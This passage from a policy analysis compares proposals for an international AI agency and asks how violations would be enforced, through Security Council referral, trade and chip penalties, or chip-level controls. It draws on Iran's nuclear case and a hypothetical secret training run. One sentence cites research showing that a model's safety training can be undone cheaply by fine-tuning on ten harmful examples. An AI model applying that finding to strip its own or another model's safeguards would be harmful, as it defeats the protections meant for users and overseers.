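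Violations by outsiders are simple to define, since anyone other than the laboratory who trains a model above the limit is breaking the moratorium. The laboratory's own conduct is harder to police, because a reckless experiment by its researchers would happen in the one place where large training runs were legal. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international research institute from their rules.

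*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper by Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), called for international governance of models such as GPT-4 that underpin many other applications. They wrote it to contribute to the agenda of the Secretary-General's new advisory body on AI. Such a UN role need not involve the Security Council, since many UN bodies advise or set standards without any power to punish.

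#### From approval to enforcement

PauseAI's proposed agency would have to approve new training runs above a certain size and the deployment of AI systems. It would therefore make its most important decision before any violation took place. The agency could refuse a developer that applied for permission, but that power would not stop one that broke the rule by training a model without asking. PauseAI prioritizes bringing in the United States and China, whose governments could act against most of the leading developers.

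Miotti and Wasil went further by assigning enforcement to an international organisation, which could punish a violator itself, ask its members to do so, or report the case to the Security Council. Scholefield and colleagues compare the plans' thresholds, audits, methods of verification and incentives to join, but they do not compare penalties or mention the Council. Their summary is good evidence that these authors wanted international bodies with real authority. It is much weaker evidence of how those bodies would deal with a violator, and it does not justify assuming that they followed the IAEA's procedure.

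#### Who has to prove that a model is safe

Who has the burden of proof would affect how often an agency found a breach. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", as companies do in other high-risk industries. If a developer did not provide it, the agency could find a breach without proving that the model would hurt anyone. The IAEA Board has a similar power when its inspectors cannot verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material.

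Nobody yet knows how to prove that an advanced model is safe. Miotti and Wasil would ideally have developers show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they accept that this isn't possible and suggest broader risk assessments instead. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A strict agency might therefore have to reject every large model, while a lenient one would rely on judgement.

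Luca Righetti wants tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. A hypothetical example is a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts create a biological weapon. Governments would find a positive result hard to dismiss, which would help an agency trying to win votes for a penalty. But such trials would be slow, and developers could carry on in the meantime.

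### How later drafts wrote the clause

#### Safety institutes that decide and states that act

Under their own proposed treaty, Scholefield and colleagues would give the decision to government AI safety institutes, which would audit models above a compute threshold. Their abstract describes an international network of institutes "with authority to pause development if risks are unacceptable". Their detailed recommendations give the institutes less authority. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, "states parties should ensure its development is paused", and states are ultimately responsible for enforcement.

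So the institutes would make the finding and governments would respond. If a government refused to pause a project, its own institute could do little, and the recommendations contain no penalty for that government. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives for joining the treaty. Other members could presumably withhold these from a government that ignored a finding.

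The finding itself might also be less independent than one would expect from a network of institutes. The most thorough tests require access to a model's inner workings, and security rules may allow only the institute in the developer's own country to run them, in which case the others would have to accept its results. Scholefield and colleagues think an international institution could reduce suspicion by conducting inspections, including some on demand like those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they treat this as an option.

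Their treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian projects, which would close the military loophole in Trager and colleagues' plan. This would also make the treaty harder to negotiate, since governments would have to open secret programmes to some kind of audit.

#### A board that can punish its members

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The agreement's Executive Council, an international board, could order a violator to give up hardware without first asking the Security Council to act.

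The drafters want such strong powers because they start from the argument that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They ask how governments should respond even if the chance were only 10 percent. Their agreement would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards existed, possibly for decades. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller would have less reason to let an international board confiscate a country's chips.

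*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, addresses the difficulty of proving what a developer intended, which could otherwise delay a finding of violation. Under *Article II*, if a developer exceeds the treaty's limits without authorisation from the treaty's own agency, its work "shall be assumed" to have a forbidden aim. That aim is evidently to create superintelligence, since the provision is part of the definition of that term.

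Under the rule, a company could not defend itself by claiming it only wanted a better chatbot. The rule would save time, but it could also treat a careless company the same as one that had set out to break the treaty. The drafters say they are not policymakers or experts in international law, and offer the text as an illustration.

#### Referral to an unnamed body

The later draft closest to the IAEA's procedure is *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, may push their use into places nobody supervises. He would rather build safeguards into AI chips and have an international body check that they work.

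The response to a violation would become more severe in stages:

1. After an initial failure to comply, the violator would have to correct the problem and accept closer monitoring.
2. If the failure continued, the violator would lose its certification, which would restrict its use of computing infrastructure covered by the system.
3. Serious or repeated violations would lead to "referral to a multilateral enforcement body".

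Gomes does not name the international body that would respond to violations. The paper compares the last step to the IAEA Board's authority to report a state to the Security Council and the General Assembly, so the body could be the Council, but the wording fits a new institution equally well. The choice matters because a permanent member could veto the Council's response, while the founders of a new body could choose a different voting rule.

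The referral might then lead states to impose export controls or cut off access to shared computing power. Gomes stresses that these measures are up to governments, as they are in the nuclear system. The international body could argue for punishing a violator, but chip suppliers would have to give up the sales.

The plan is more specific about when inspectors should investigate. They would do so if a user's computing patterns did not match its declared work, if it missed a scheduled report, if a credible third party reported a violation, or if a training run crossed an agreed threshold. These signs would not prove a breach. Gomes does not say who would decide that a violation was serious enough for referral.

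#### Giving several states the keys

Like Belfield, Gomes would build part of the response into the chips. A chip that missed a regular compliance check would lose some of its capabilities. This would work faster than a referral, but a government could misuse the same controls to suppress research or damage a commercial rival.

Gomes would require several parties to approve any order to slow chips or revoke a licence. Under one version, the chips would act only on instructions cryptographically signed by enough of those parties. The idea resembles nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open.

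How easily states could block an order would depend on how many signatures it needed. If seven states held keys and an order needed five signatures, any three states could block it. If it needed all seven, every state would have a veto. Gomes doesn't specify the number of signatures or which states would hold keys. A system meant to restrain the United States or China would work poorly if either could block an order against itself, though neither may be willing to join without that power.

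Older chips without the safeguards would also stay in use for years. A greater weakness is that some dangerous changes to a model take almost no computing power. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undermined a model's safety training with ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. Someone who did this to a downloaded model on an ordinary computer would use far less computing power than any threshold for large training runs, so the inspectors would probably have nothing to refer.

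## What silence about violations meant

In a 2023 statement, OpenAI called for "something like an IAEA" but specified no consequence for a violation. The Elders did much the same. They may have thought that naming the IAEA implied reporting violations to the Security Council, deliberately left the question for later, or overlooked it.

If the name "IAEA for AI" implied referring violations to the UN Security Council, OpenAI endorsed a procedure in which the United States could veto any binding UN penalty against an American company. Otherwise, OpenAI endorsed an inspector and left open what would happen after an inspection.

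### Whether naming the IAEA implied referral

The argument that it did is short:

1. The IAEA refers breaches to the Security Council.
2. The text adopts the IAEA as its model.
3. Therefore the text adopts referral to the Security Council.

The claim about the IAEA is true, since its Statute requires the Board to report any noncompliance it finds. The weak point is the word "adopts", because the conclusion follows only if an author adopted the whole model, and an author may have borrowed only parts of it.

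OpenAI clearly did not want to copy the IAEA in full. The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts five countries from compulsory IAEA inspections, and an AI version would presumably exempt the United States, where OpenAI is based. Yet OpenAI wanted the authority to cover "any effort" above a certain threshold. The IAEA also promotes nuclear technology, while OpenAI wanted its agency to focus on existential risk. The powers OpenAI listed are therefore the best guide to what it was borrowing. The list ends in "etc.", which could include referring violations to another body, but every power it names is one the authority would use directly on developers.

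Ho and colleagues borrowed even more selectively, drawing on the IAEA for two of their four proposed bodies. They compared the Governance Organization to the IAEA, the aviation agency ICAO and the anti-money-laundering body FATF, and used the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank as a precedent for the Frontier AI Collaborative. If comparing the Governance Organization to these bodies had meant adopting their penalties, it would have had referral to the UN Security Council, ICAO's suspension of voting rights and FATF's blacklist. In a separate article, Law and Ho drew lessons from the IAEA's dual mission to promote and control nuclear technology.

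This kind of borrowing is normal. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Her main finding is that authors use the comparison for much more than copying an institution. Some take concepts such as deterrence, some take warnings about what failed, and some show that governments once seriously discussed very ambitious controls. Hatz counts OpenAI's proposed agency among the proposals that adapt nuclear mechanisms, but a proposal would qualify by adapting inspection alone.

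Authors who wanted the Council involved usually said so. In 2021 Simon Chesterman proposed an agency modelled on the IAEA, and he still wrote a separate sentence about when the Council might act. Nindler, whose proposal also followed the IAEA model closely, explicitly mentioned force under the UN Charter.

Referral to the Security Council would not suit OpenAI's plan well in any case, because the plan seems to place the duty on developers, and the Council's decisions bind states, not companies. The nuclear system makes governments answer for private operators, but OpenAI did not propose making them answer for AI developers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) concluded that any system like the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would at least have to specify the legal responsibilities of major technology companies.

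The argument for implied referral is stronger for The Elders. They named the treaty and the IAEA without listing the features they wanted, so there is some reason to think they meant the whole arrangement.

### Readers who filled the gap themselves

The clearest evidence that readers made the inference comes from Trager and colleagues. In a passage on alternatives to their own plan, they wrote that there were proposals to centralise "monitoring and inspection of all AI activities" in a body like the IAEA, "referring violations to the UN Security Council". Their footnote cites OpenAI's statement and the July paper by Ho and colleagues, neither of which mentions the Council.

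The reference to the July paper is odd because Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both papers. They may have been reporting what they meant in July, in which case the footnote is good evidence that the July paper implied referral.

The sentence is also wrong about scope, because neither OpenAI nor Ho and colleagues proposed inspecting all AI activities. OpenAI wanted to leave models below a "significant capability threshold" alone, and Ho and colleagues wanted their organisation to concentrate on advanced systems that pose global risks. Trager and colleagues were probably describing a generic nuclear-style agency to compare with their own, and cited the closest examples they had.

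Their introduction supports this. After citing statements by OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, the UN Secretary-General and others, they write that even those calling for international governance "appear to have only nascent ideas" about what would be feasible and work best. People whose ideas were that undeveloped had probably not settled on a referral procedure.

The Carnegie Endowment filled the same gap differently. It wrote in its summary of OpenAI's proposal that the world community would empower the authority to "enforce safety standards", while OpenAI had written only that the authority could "test for compliance" with them. Carnegie noted that the IAEA reports to the Security Council and the General Assembly, but did not present this as part of OpenAI's plan.

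So one group of specialists thought OpenAI was proposing an agency that would refer violations to the Council, while another thought the agency would enforce standards itself. Their disagreement suggests that the name probably had no settled meaning on this point. Haydn Belfield's summary of the model, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, leaves out referral. It gives the IAEA three main tasks: developing safeguards standards, monitoring and inspecting, and promoting research and the sharing of benefits.

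### Whether the authors postponed the question

OpenAI's wording suggests that its ideas were at an early stage. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever put them under the heading "A starting point", called them "initial thinking", and wrote that "we are likely to eventually need" the agency. This is good evidence that they were postponing the agency as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they had considered penalties and chosen to leave them for later. They admitted that they did not know how the public could set the limits on AI, and they could have said the same about penalties.

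Authors who deliberately postpone something usually say when they will return to it. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the system's structure within six months. By then, governments would have decided which risks it covered, how it would write standards and how it would work with national regulators. Certified states might have to ban trade with violators, but only after "some lead time". Belfield also schedules his strongest measure late. His chip agreement begins with a registry of advanced chips, then adds audits and security features built into the chips, and reinforces the inspecting agency's safeguards only in its last phase.

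This order makes practical sense because an agency's membership determines which penalties it can use. Members can cut off a violator's advanced chips, for example, only if the main suppliers have joined. China's decision to join might depend on whether its rivals would control the penalty. An author who picks a penalty first may pick one that the eventual members cannot impose or would not accept.

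Rules without penalties can also do some good while governments argue. Carnegie points to the UN Human Rights Council, where countries assess one another's records, and to the International Labour Organization, whose members submit periodic assessments of their own compliance. It suggests similar arrangements for AI might be feasible even among countries that are not natural partners.

The record of AI governance is less encouraging. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than a quarter of them went on to work with UNESCO on the tools it proposed for carrying out the recommendation. The others faced no repercussions because the recommendation was not binding.

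#### What nuclear history suggests about the order

The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for leaving penalties until later. In 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the UN with a US proposal, the Baruch Plan, for an international organisation that would control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. He also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator, and the plan failed.

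That does not show that the penalties caused the plan to fail. Hatz's review attributes the loss of support to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics, and cites a study which concluded that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. A plan with milder penalties might have failed for the same reasons.

The IAEA's history is a good precedent for starting with modest inspections, but not for leaving out the rule on referral. Roberts and colleagues observe that the Agency, created in 1957, gained substantive powers only after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Belfield adds that its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors. But the Statute had included the duty to report violators since 1956. Governments thus agreed on where to report violations long before they agreed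 to extensive inspections.

Waiting is also risky because the chance to agree may be brief. Hatz describes 1944 to 1951 as a period when the shock of the atomic bomb led governments to seriously consider proposals that would normally have seemed naive or extreme. Chatham House (2026), a policy institute in London, expects something similar with AI. It argues that international governance has failed so far because the political economy of AI makes coordination "close to impossible", and that states and companies should prepare to push for coordination after a crisis. If that is right, negotiators may have very little time, and it would help to have a noncompliance provision already drafted.

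#### What the authors did next

Authors who had deliberately postponed the question of violations would be expected to return to it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* appeared on 11 July 2023, and by 25 August three of its authors, Ho, Trager and Carnegie, had helped to produce a detailed plan for trade penalties. They were probably already thinking about enforcement when they left it out of the July paper.

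OpenAI's founders described the order in which rules should be introduced, but their statement did not say when they would return to penalties. This makes it harder to believe that they deliberately postponed the subject in their case, although they may also have had commercial or diplomatic reasons for staying quiet.

### Whether the authors overlooked it

OpenAI's silence about violations was probably not due to ignorance of how the IAEA works. The acknowledgements in its statement list six people, including Helen Toner, an AI policy specialist, and Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote the July paper. However, specialists can miss things, and the acknowledgements do not show what advice anyone gave.

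If the gap was obvious, critics should have pointed it out. Few of them did, and most objected on other grounds.

Afina and Lewis (2023) published an early critique, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, with Chatham House on 28 June, five weeks after OpenAI's statement. They argued that no hard scientific evidence showed AI posed an existential risk, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do. They also thought IAEA-style verification would fail for AI. Nuclear weapons need special materials, and inspectors can detect even tiny traces of them, but AI is mostly software with many uses, and open-source models make it even harder to contain.

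Afina and Lewis did not complain that the proposals were vague or lacked penalties. They praised the IAEA's record on noncompliance, writing that it had found several cases and, except in North Korea, had helped significantly to reverse the behaviour. They did not mention the Security Council there, although Lewis had directed Chatham House's international security programme and certainly knew the Council's role. Writers can leave the Council out of a short article without having forgotten it, and the same could be true of OpenAI's single paragraph.

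They preferred a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's for releasing AI products, with staged launches, audits and risk assessments. Under that system, national law would presumably deal with violators. Internationally, they wanted a body inspired by the UN's climate panel, which gathers evidence and has no violators to punish.

Roberts and colleagues, writing in *International Affairs*, had a longer list of objections. They thought a central agency's mandate would be brittle because the technology changes so fast. Because AI affects so many sectors, the agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to companies' private work. Large technology companies would also have strong commercial reasons to influence the agency, which would presumably make it lenient towards them. They preferred to strengthen existing institutions and coordinate them better.

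The 2023 calls raised enforcement only as a general problem: with no government above them, states cannot be sure that anyone will enforce any treaty. The calls used the word "vague" to describe the AI principles that the G20 countries had endorsed. All of those countries support fairness, for example, yet the EU's approach involves banning facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity.

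Belfield came closest to calling the agency proposals empty. Looking back at mid-2023, when academics, companies, states and leaders including the Pope were calling for an IAEA for AI, he wrote that there was "not a substantive positive proposal at the time". His criticism covers much more than penalties, but it applies only to the early months, because he treats the August plan by Trager and colleagues as substantive and the closest to his own.

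Belfield sorted the critics' objections into three groups: governments did not agree about the risk, AI was intangible software, and the IAEA was itself a failure. Only the third bears much on enforcement, and it concerns the IAEA's record rather than gaps in the AI proposals. Belfield replied that, by most assessments, the IAEA has been remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for noncompliance. He did not discuss how well the world had punished violators once they were found.

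Hatz's survey shows the same imbalance. She cites four works on the difficulty of monitoring and controlling software, and one, by Akash Wasil, on the IAEA's own problems with enforcement. Trager and colleagues were unusual in objecting to referral itself, which they considered too political and too slow. To make that objection, they had to attribute referral to authors who had never proposed it.

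The critics were looking for faults, and most of them also missed the question of violations, which makes it more plausible that the proposals left it out by accident. In mid-2023 the argument was about whether AI was dangerous enough to need inspectors and whether inspectors could do the job. OpenAI's founders were probably focused on the same questions. They put off the whole agency, and most likely never got to the question of what it should do about a violator.

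## Which response would reach a violator: the Security Council or states acting through trade

Chesterman and Nindler wanted the option of taking the worst AI cases to the Security Council, while Trager and colleagues wanted governments to punish a violator by closing their markets to it. Other fields have tried both approaches. Iran is the best test of referral because the IAEA Board has reported it to the Council twice, in 2006 and in 2026. The Board used much the same procedure both times, but the Council reacted very differently.

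### Iran and the 2006 referral

Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. IAEA inspections followed. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and voted in February 2006 to report it to the Security Council.

That July the Council demanded that Iran suspend uranium enrichment. In December it imposed sanctions, including asset freezes and limits on sensitive nuclear trade, and it added to them in 2007, 2008 and 2010, according to the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group that favours diplomacy with Iran. No permanent member vetoed these resolutions, but 15 months still passed between the Board's finding and the first sanctions.

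In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and extensive inspections in a deal with the Security Council's five permanent members and Germany, in exchange for sanctions relief. It is hard to say how much credit the Council deserves because, as NIAC points out, the United States had imposed much broader sanctions of its own, which also cut Iran's trade with other countries. Iran's non-oil economy hardly grew between 2012 and 2015, according to World Bank figures cited by NIAC, though sanctions were not the only cause. The UN resolutions probably made it easier for other governments to go along with American pressure. So the best example of a successful referral is also an example of state enforcement.

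The deal broke down because the United States acted alone. It withdrew in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, although Iran was still complying according to IAEA reports. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits a year later and cut back inspections in 2021. A government that can impose a penalty alone can also restore it without anyone's agreement, whatever inspectors report. A country deciding whether to shut down a forbidden AI project in return for chips would have to consider that risk.

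### The 2025 finding and the return of the old sanctions

In its resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material amounted to noncompliance, that the Agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, and that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence. The Board acknowledged that the Statute required a report to the Council, but wrote that it "will address the timing and content of the report" later.

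Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. Before the attacks, it had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site but does not know how much survived in total. In July, a UN official told the Council that the IAEA had lost track of material and equipment across all of Iran's declared facilities after new attacks began in February 2026, and had concluded that it could not restore that knowledge (United Nations, *Non-proliferation*, automatic transcript).

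Yudkowsky argued that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Airstrikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also left inspectors knowing less about where the enriched uranium was. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips but leave inspectors knowing less about where copies of the model were, and a copy of a model is much easier to hide than 200 kg of uranium.

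The UN sanctions returned in September 2025 without the Board's report, through a "snapback" mechanism that the Council had included when it endorsed the 2015 deal. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's allies could normally veto sanctions against it, but a veto in this vote could only help to restore them.

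France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the mechanism in August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief received four votes, five short of the nine it needed, according to a UN meeting summary. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that a second attempt a week later failed by the same margin. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions to have been back in force since 27 September.

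Snapback is the part of the Iranian record most useful to someone drafting an AI treaty. Like the stronger version of Trager and colleagues' trade ban, it made punishment the default and required the violator's supporters to gather votes to stop it. But the Council could set it up only because it had already imposed sanctions and was offering to lift them. It has no AI sanctions to suspend, so the permanent members would have to agree to a penalty before anyone had broken the rules. Two of them would know that their own companies might be the first to break them.

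The default did not settle the matter either. Russia and China say that snapback never took effect and that the Council finished with the Iranian issue when the 2015 resolution expired in October 2025. According to a UN transcript, Russia told the Council in March 2026 that the two countries had blocked the adoption of the Council's programme of work for that month because of the dispute. In July they tried to stop the Council from discussing Iran at all, but lost by 11 votes to 2. They could not use their vetoes because the vote was procedural.

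### What the Council did after the 2026 referral

In June 2026 the Board regretted that Iran had done nothing for a year to remedy its noncompliance, but it again put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. That resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The remaining member of the 35 could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to the Associated Press' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. The vote to report came 15 months after the Board had found Iran in noncompliance, about as long as it took for UN sanctions to follow the 2005 finding.

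Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the referral had no legal basis, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel of experts that monitors the Iran sanctions. Eleven members voted for it and two abstained, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The panel could not punish anyone, but it gathered evidence on who was evading the sanctions, so the veto blocked a source of evidence that would support penalties. The United States said it would concentrate on finding a chair for the sanctions committee and updating the list of sanctioned people and companies.

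The General Assembly cannot override a veto, but since 2022 it has held a debate after every one, and it debated this one on 1 October. China defended its vote by citing the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

The Council met on 27 October to discuss the referral. IAEA head Rafael Grossi urged Iran to give inspectors access without further delay, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran says that the war has made safe access impossible and that it will let inspections resume only as part of a wider agreement.

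*IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) quotes an interview in which Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility." It probably was futile as a way to obtain new UN sanctions. A spokesperson for Iran's foreign ministry reasonably asked why Western governments needed another referral if they believed the earlier sanctions were already back. The best answer is that the referral gave governments a new formal basis for acting on their own, which neither Russia nor China can prevent.

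Russia and China allowed sanctions in 2006 but would not let experts monitor the sanctions in 2026, although the rule requiring the IAEA Board to report noncompliance had not changed. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's reporting clause word for word would depend in the same way on relations among the Security Council's permanent members.

### Chemical weapons in Syria and Ukraine

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, was modelled on the IAEA and has had similar trouble. Its members suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the convention, but Wasil notes that opponents blocked stricter measures in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's support.

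Syria and Iran each had a permanent member of the Security Council willing to protect them, so the veto protects more countries than the five that hold it. If an AI company moved to a country friendly with the United States or China, it might get the same protection.

Wasil also describes a case against a permanent member, Russia. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had attacked Ukrainian soldiers with chemical weapons. The OPCW opened no official investigation, so the American accusation never became an international finding. But Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, and the United States imposed sanctions on it. Those sanctions show that other states can penalise a permanent member without the Security Council. They are weaker evidence of how states would respond to an AI violation, because the United States already had many reasons to penalise Russia and was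 not one of Russia's major customers.

### The claim that the IAEA model has "already failed"

Watson wrote in 2023 that the IAEA model had "already failed". Belfield argued against such critics that the Agency had done remarkably well at building agreement on safeguards and watching for noncompliance. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, likewise credits the safeguards system with "significant success" in monitoring nuclear technology.

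Krawec looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the Agency's verification tools. Independent researchers could set up a public database of model releases, patents and chip shipments without anyone's permission, but a full inventory of the hardware in a data centre would require a central body with the power to demand it. Monitoring and enforcement are hard to separate completely, partly because the more revealing the information is, the more likely it is that someone will have to compel its disclosure.

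Watson is judging the system's enforcement, while Belfield is defending its monitoring. In Iran, inspectors did what the drafters of the Statute intended. They found uranium particles at places the government had never declared, pressed for explanations for years and gave the Board enough evidence for a finding. If "failed" means that a violator can defy the Agency after being caught, the record since 2025 supports Watson, and good monitoring doesn't change that. Belfield's defence has also become weaker, at least in Iran, now that inspectors can't see most of what matters.

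Still, a few prominent violators are a poor basis for judging the whole system. Some governments may have followed the rules because they expected inspectors to catch violations and other states to respond. Those successes leave no record, so they are easy to undercount or exaggerate.

### What the evidence on trade measures supports

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on trade, drawing on 224 studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently worked as intended, while most others did not. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed capable of making treaties more effective.

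This is good evidence against an AI treaty with no penalties, but weaker evidence for using trade as the penalty. The successful agreements were about trade or finance, and governments tend to comply with those because they profit from them directly. An AI safety treaty would require countries to give up something they want and would use trade to punish refusal. Governments may also accept strong enforcement mainly where they already plan to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

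Anti-money-laundering rules are a closer comparison, because FATF's rules are not about trade and states apply the financial pressure themselves. In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), FATF said that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its standards into law or regulation, up from 36% in 2012. The threat of the black list probably contributed to this large increase, though there is no comparison group of countries that escaped the pressure. The figure also measures only what FATF calls technical compliance, and the same report found that many countries were still not applying their rules effectively. For AI, this suggests that market pressure can get licensing laws passed, but it doesn't show that a regulator would then use such a law against its country's most valuable company.

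The United States has used access to its large aviation market to improve another country's regulator, without a vote by any international body. In May 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) downgraded Mexico's safety rating because Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. The FAA restored the rating in September 2023, after Mexico had made changes.

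The FAA's pressure on Mexico took 28 months to work, however, so trade pressure is not necessarily faster than the Security Council when a national regulator is at fault. Conditions also favoured the FAA, because both countries had already accepted the same international standards and Mexico wanted its airlines to grow in the American market. An uncooperative government that thought its AI programme was vital to national security would be much harder to influence.

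#### The American chip rule of November 2026

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers could not import such chips and had been renting them in other countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the rule in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

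The rule could have a serious effect. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. The rule also shows that a supplier can restrict rented computing power as well as chip shipments, provided it can find out who the data centre's customers are.

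But this is one state denying supply, not enforcing an agreement. No international body has found that Moonshot or China broke an AI safety standard, and no agreed standard exists. A Chinese company could not regain access just by passing a safety test. The rule would also leave the United States with less to withhold if China later joined an agreement and violated it, unless the United States had first relaxed its controls as a reward for joining.

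### A secret training run in two countries

Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without approval. A company secretly trains one with three times that amount. A former employee gives evidence of this to the international agency, but the company refuses to withdraw the model and its government backs the company.

In one version of the case, the company is in a small state that imports its chips, sells AI services abroad and has no protector on the Security Council. In the other, it is in the United States or China, the permanent members with leading AI industries. The table shows where the response under each plan would stop. The last row covers an AI agency with the IAEA's noncompliance provision but without the exemption for the leading powers.

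| Plan | Small state | Permanent member |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's statement | At the company's refusal | At the company's refusal |
| Ho and colleagues | After the audit, for lack of a body to make a finding | In the same place, with less chance that governments would act by themselves |
| Trager and colleagues | After the loss of markets and chips, with copies of the model possibly still in use | At decertification, or soon after if members will not give up trade with the country |
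| IAEA-style clause | At the Council's sanctions, perhaps more than a year later | At the veto, after a public finding |

#### The small state

The authority OpenAI proposed could restrict the model's deployment. A company worried about its reputation might then give in, but this one does not, and OpenAI's plan describes no further response.

Ho and colleagues' Governance Organization might audit the company and confirm the employee's account. Some governments might already have made imports or chip sales conditional on a country taking part in the system. Each would still have to decide for itself whether a country that had joined but was protecting a violator counted as taking part. The small state could still get the chips it needed if one supplier stopped selling to it but another continued.

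Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the country would be in breach if its government refused to act on the company's secret run, not merely because the run took place. After an audit, the IAIO could withhold the country's certificate, and in the stronger version all certified states would have to close their markets. If the company earned $1 billion a year from the model and the country exported $10 billion of AI products, the government would be risking ten times what it was protecting. It would probably give in, although it could try to save the project by transferring it to the armed forces. If it did give in, the regulator could punish the company but could not recover copies that others had already taken.

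The IAEA-style clause would treat the company's violation as the state's own. The board could make a finding by majority vote and report it to the Council, which could order every UN member to cut off trade. This is potentially the strongest of the four penalties because it would bind countries that had never joined the AI agreement. But at the pace of the first Iranian case, sanctions would begin 15 months after the finding. If compute costs fell as fast as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $24 million by then, and many more companies could afford to build one.

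If the small state had an ally with a Security Council veto, the clause would get no further than it did with Iran in 2026. Trade restrictions could still work, because the ally could not stop other countries from closing their markets. The ally might reduce the damage by buying the company's products and supplying it with chips, which the United States or China would be best placed to do.

#### The permanent member

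Under an IAEA-style clause, the accused country could lose the board's vote on the finding and then veto any Security Council response. If the drafters had also copied the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exemption for the leading powers, inspectors might have no right to examine the project, and the case could go no further than the employee's accusation.

Trager and colleagues' plan avoids the veto, so in theory it would get further than a Security Council response, but the size of the American and Chinese markets would make it hard to enforce against either country. Withholding chips would add little to the pressure on China, which has already lost access to many of them. It would put even less pressure on the United States, because the companies that design the leading AI chips are based there. The IAIO's board would know this when it voted, and might find reasons to keep the country certified.

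The treaty could combine the stronger parts of both plans by having the board's finding go directly to all members and trigger their trade restrictions, without a Security Council decision. A patron on the Council could then no longer shield a violator, as happened with Syria. Trade restrictions would still be hard to use against the United States or China because their markets are so large.

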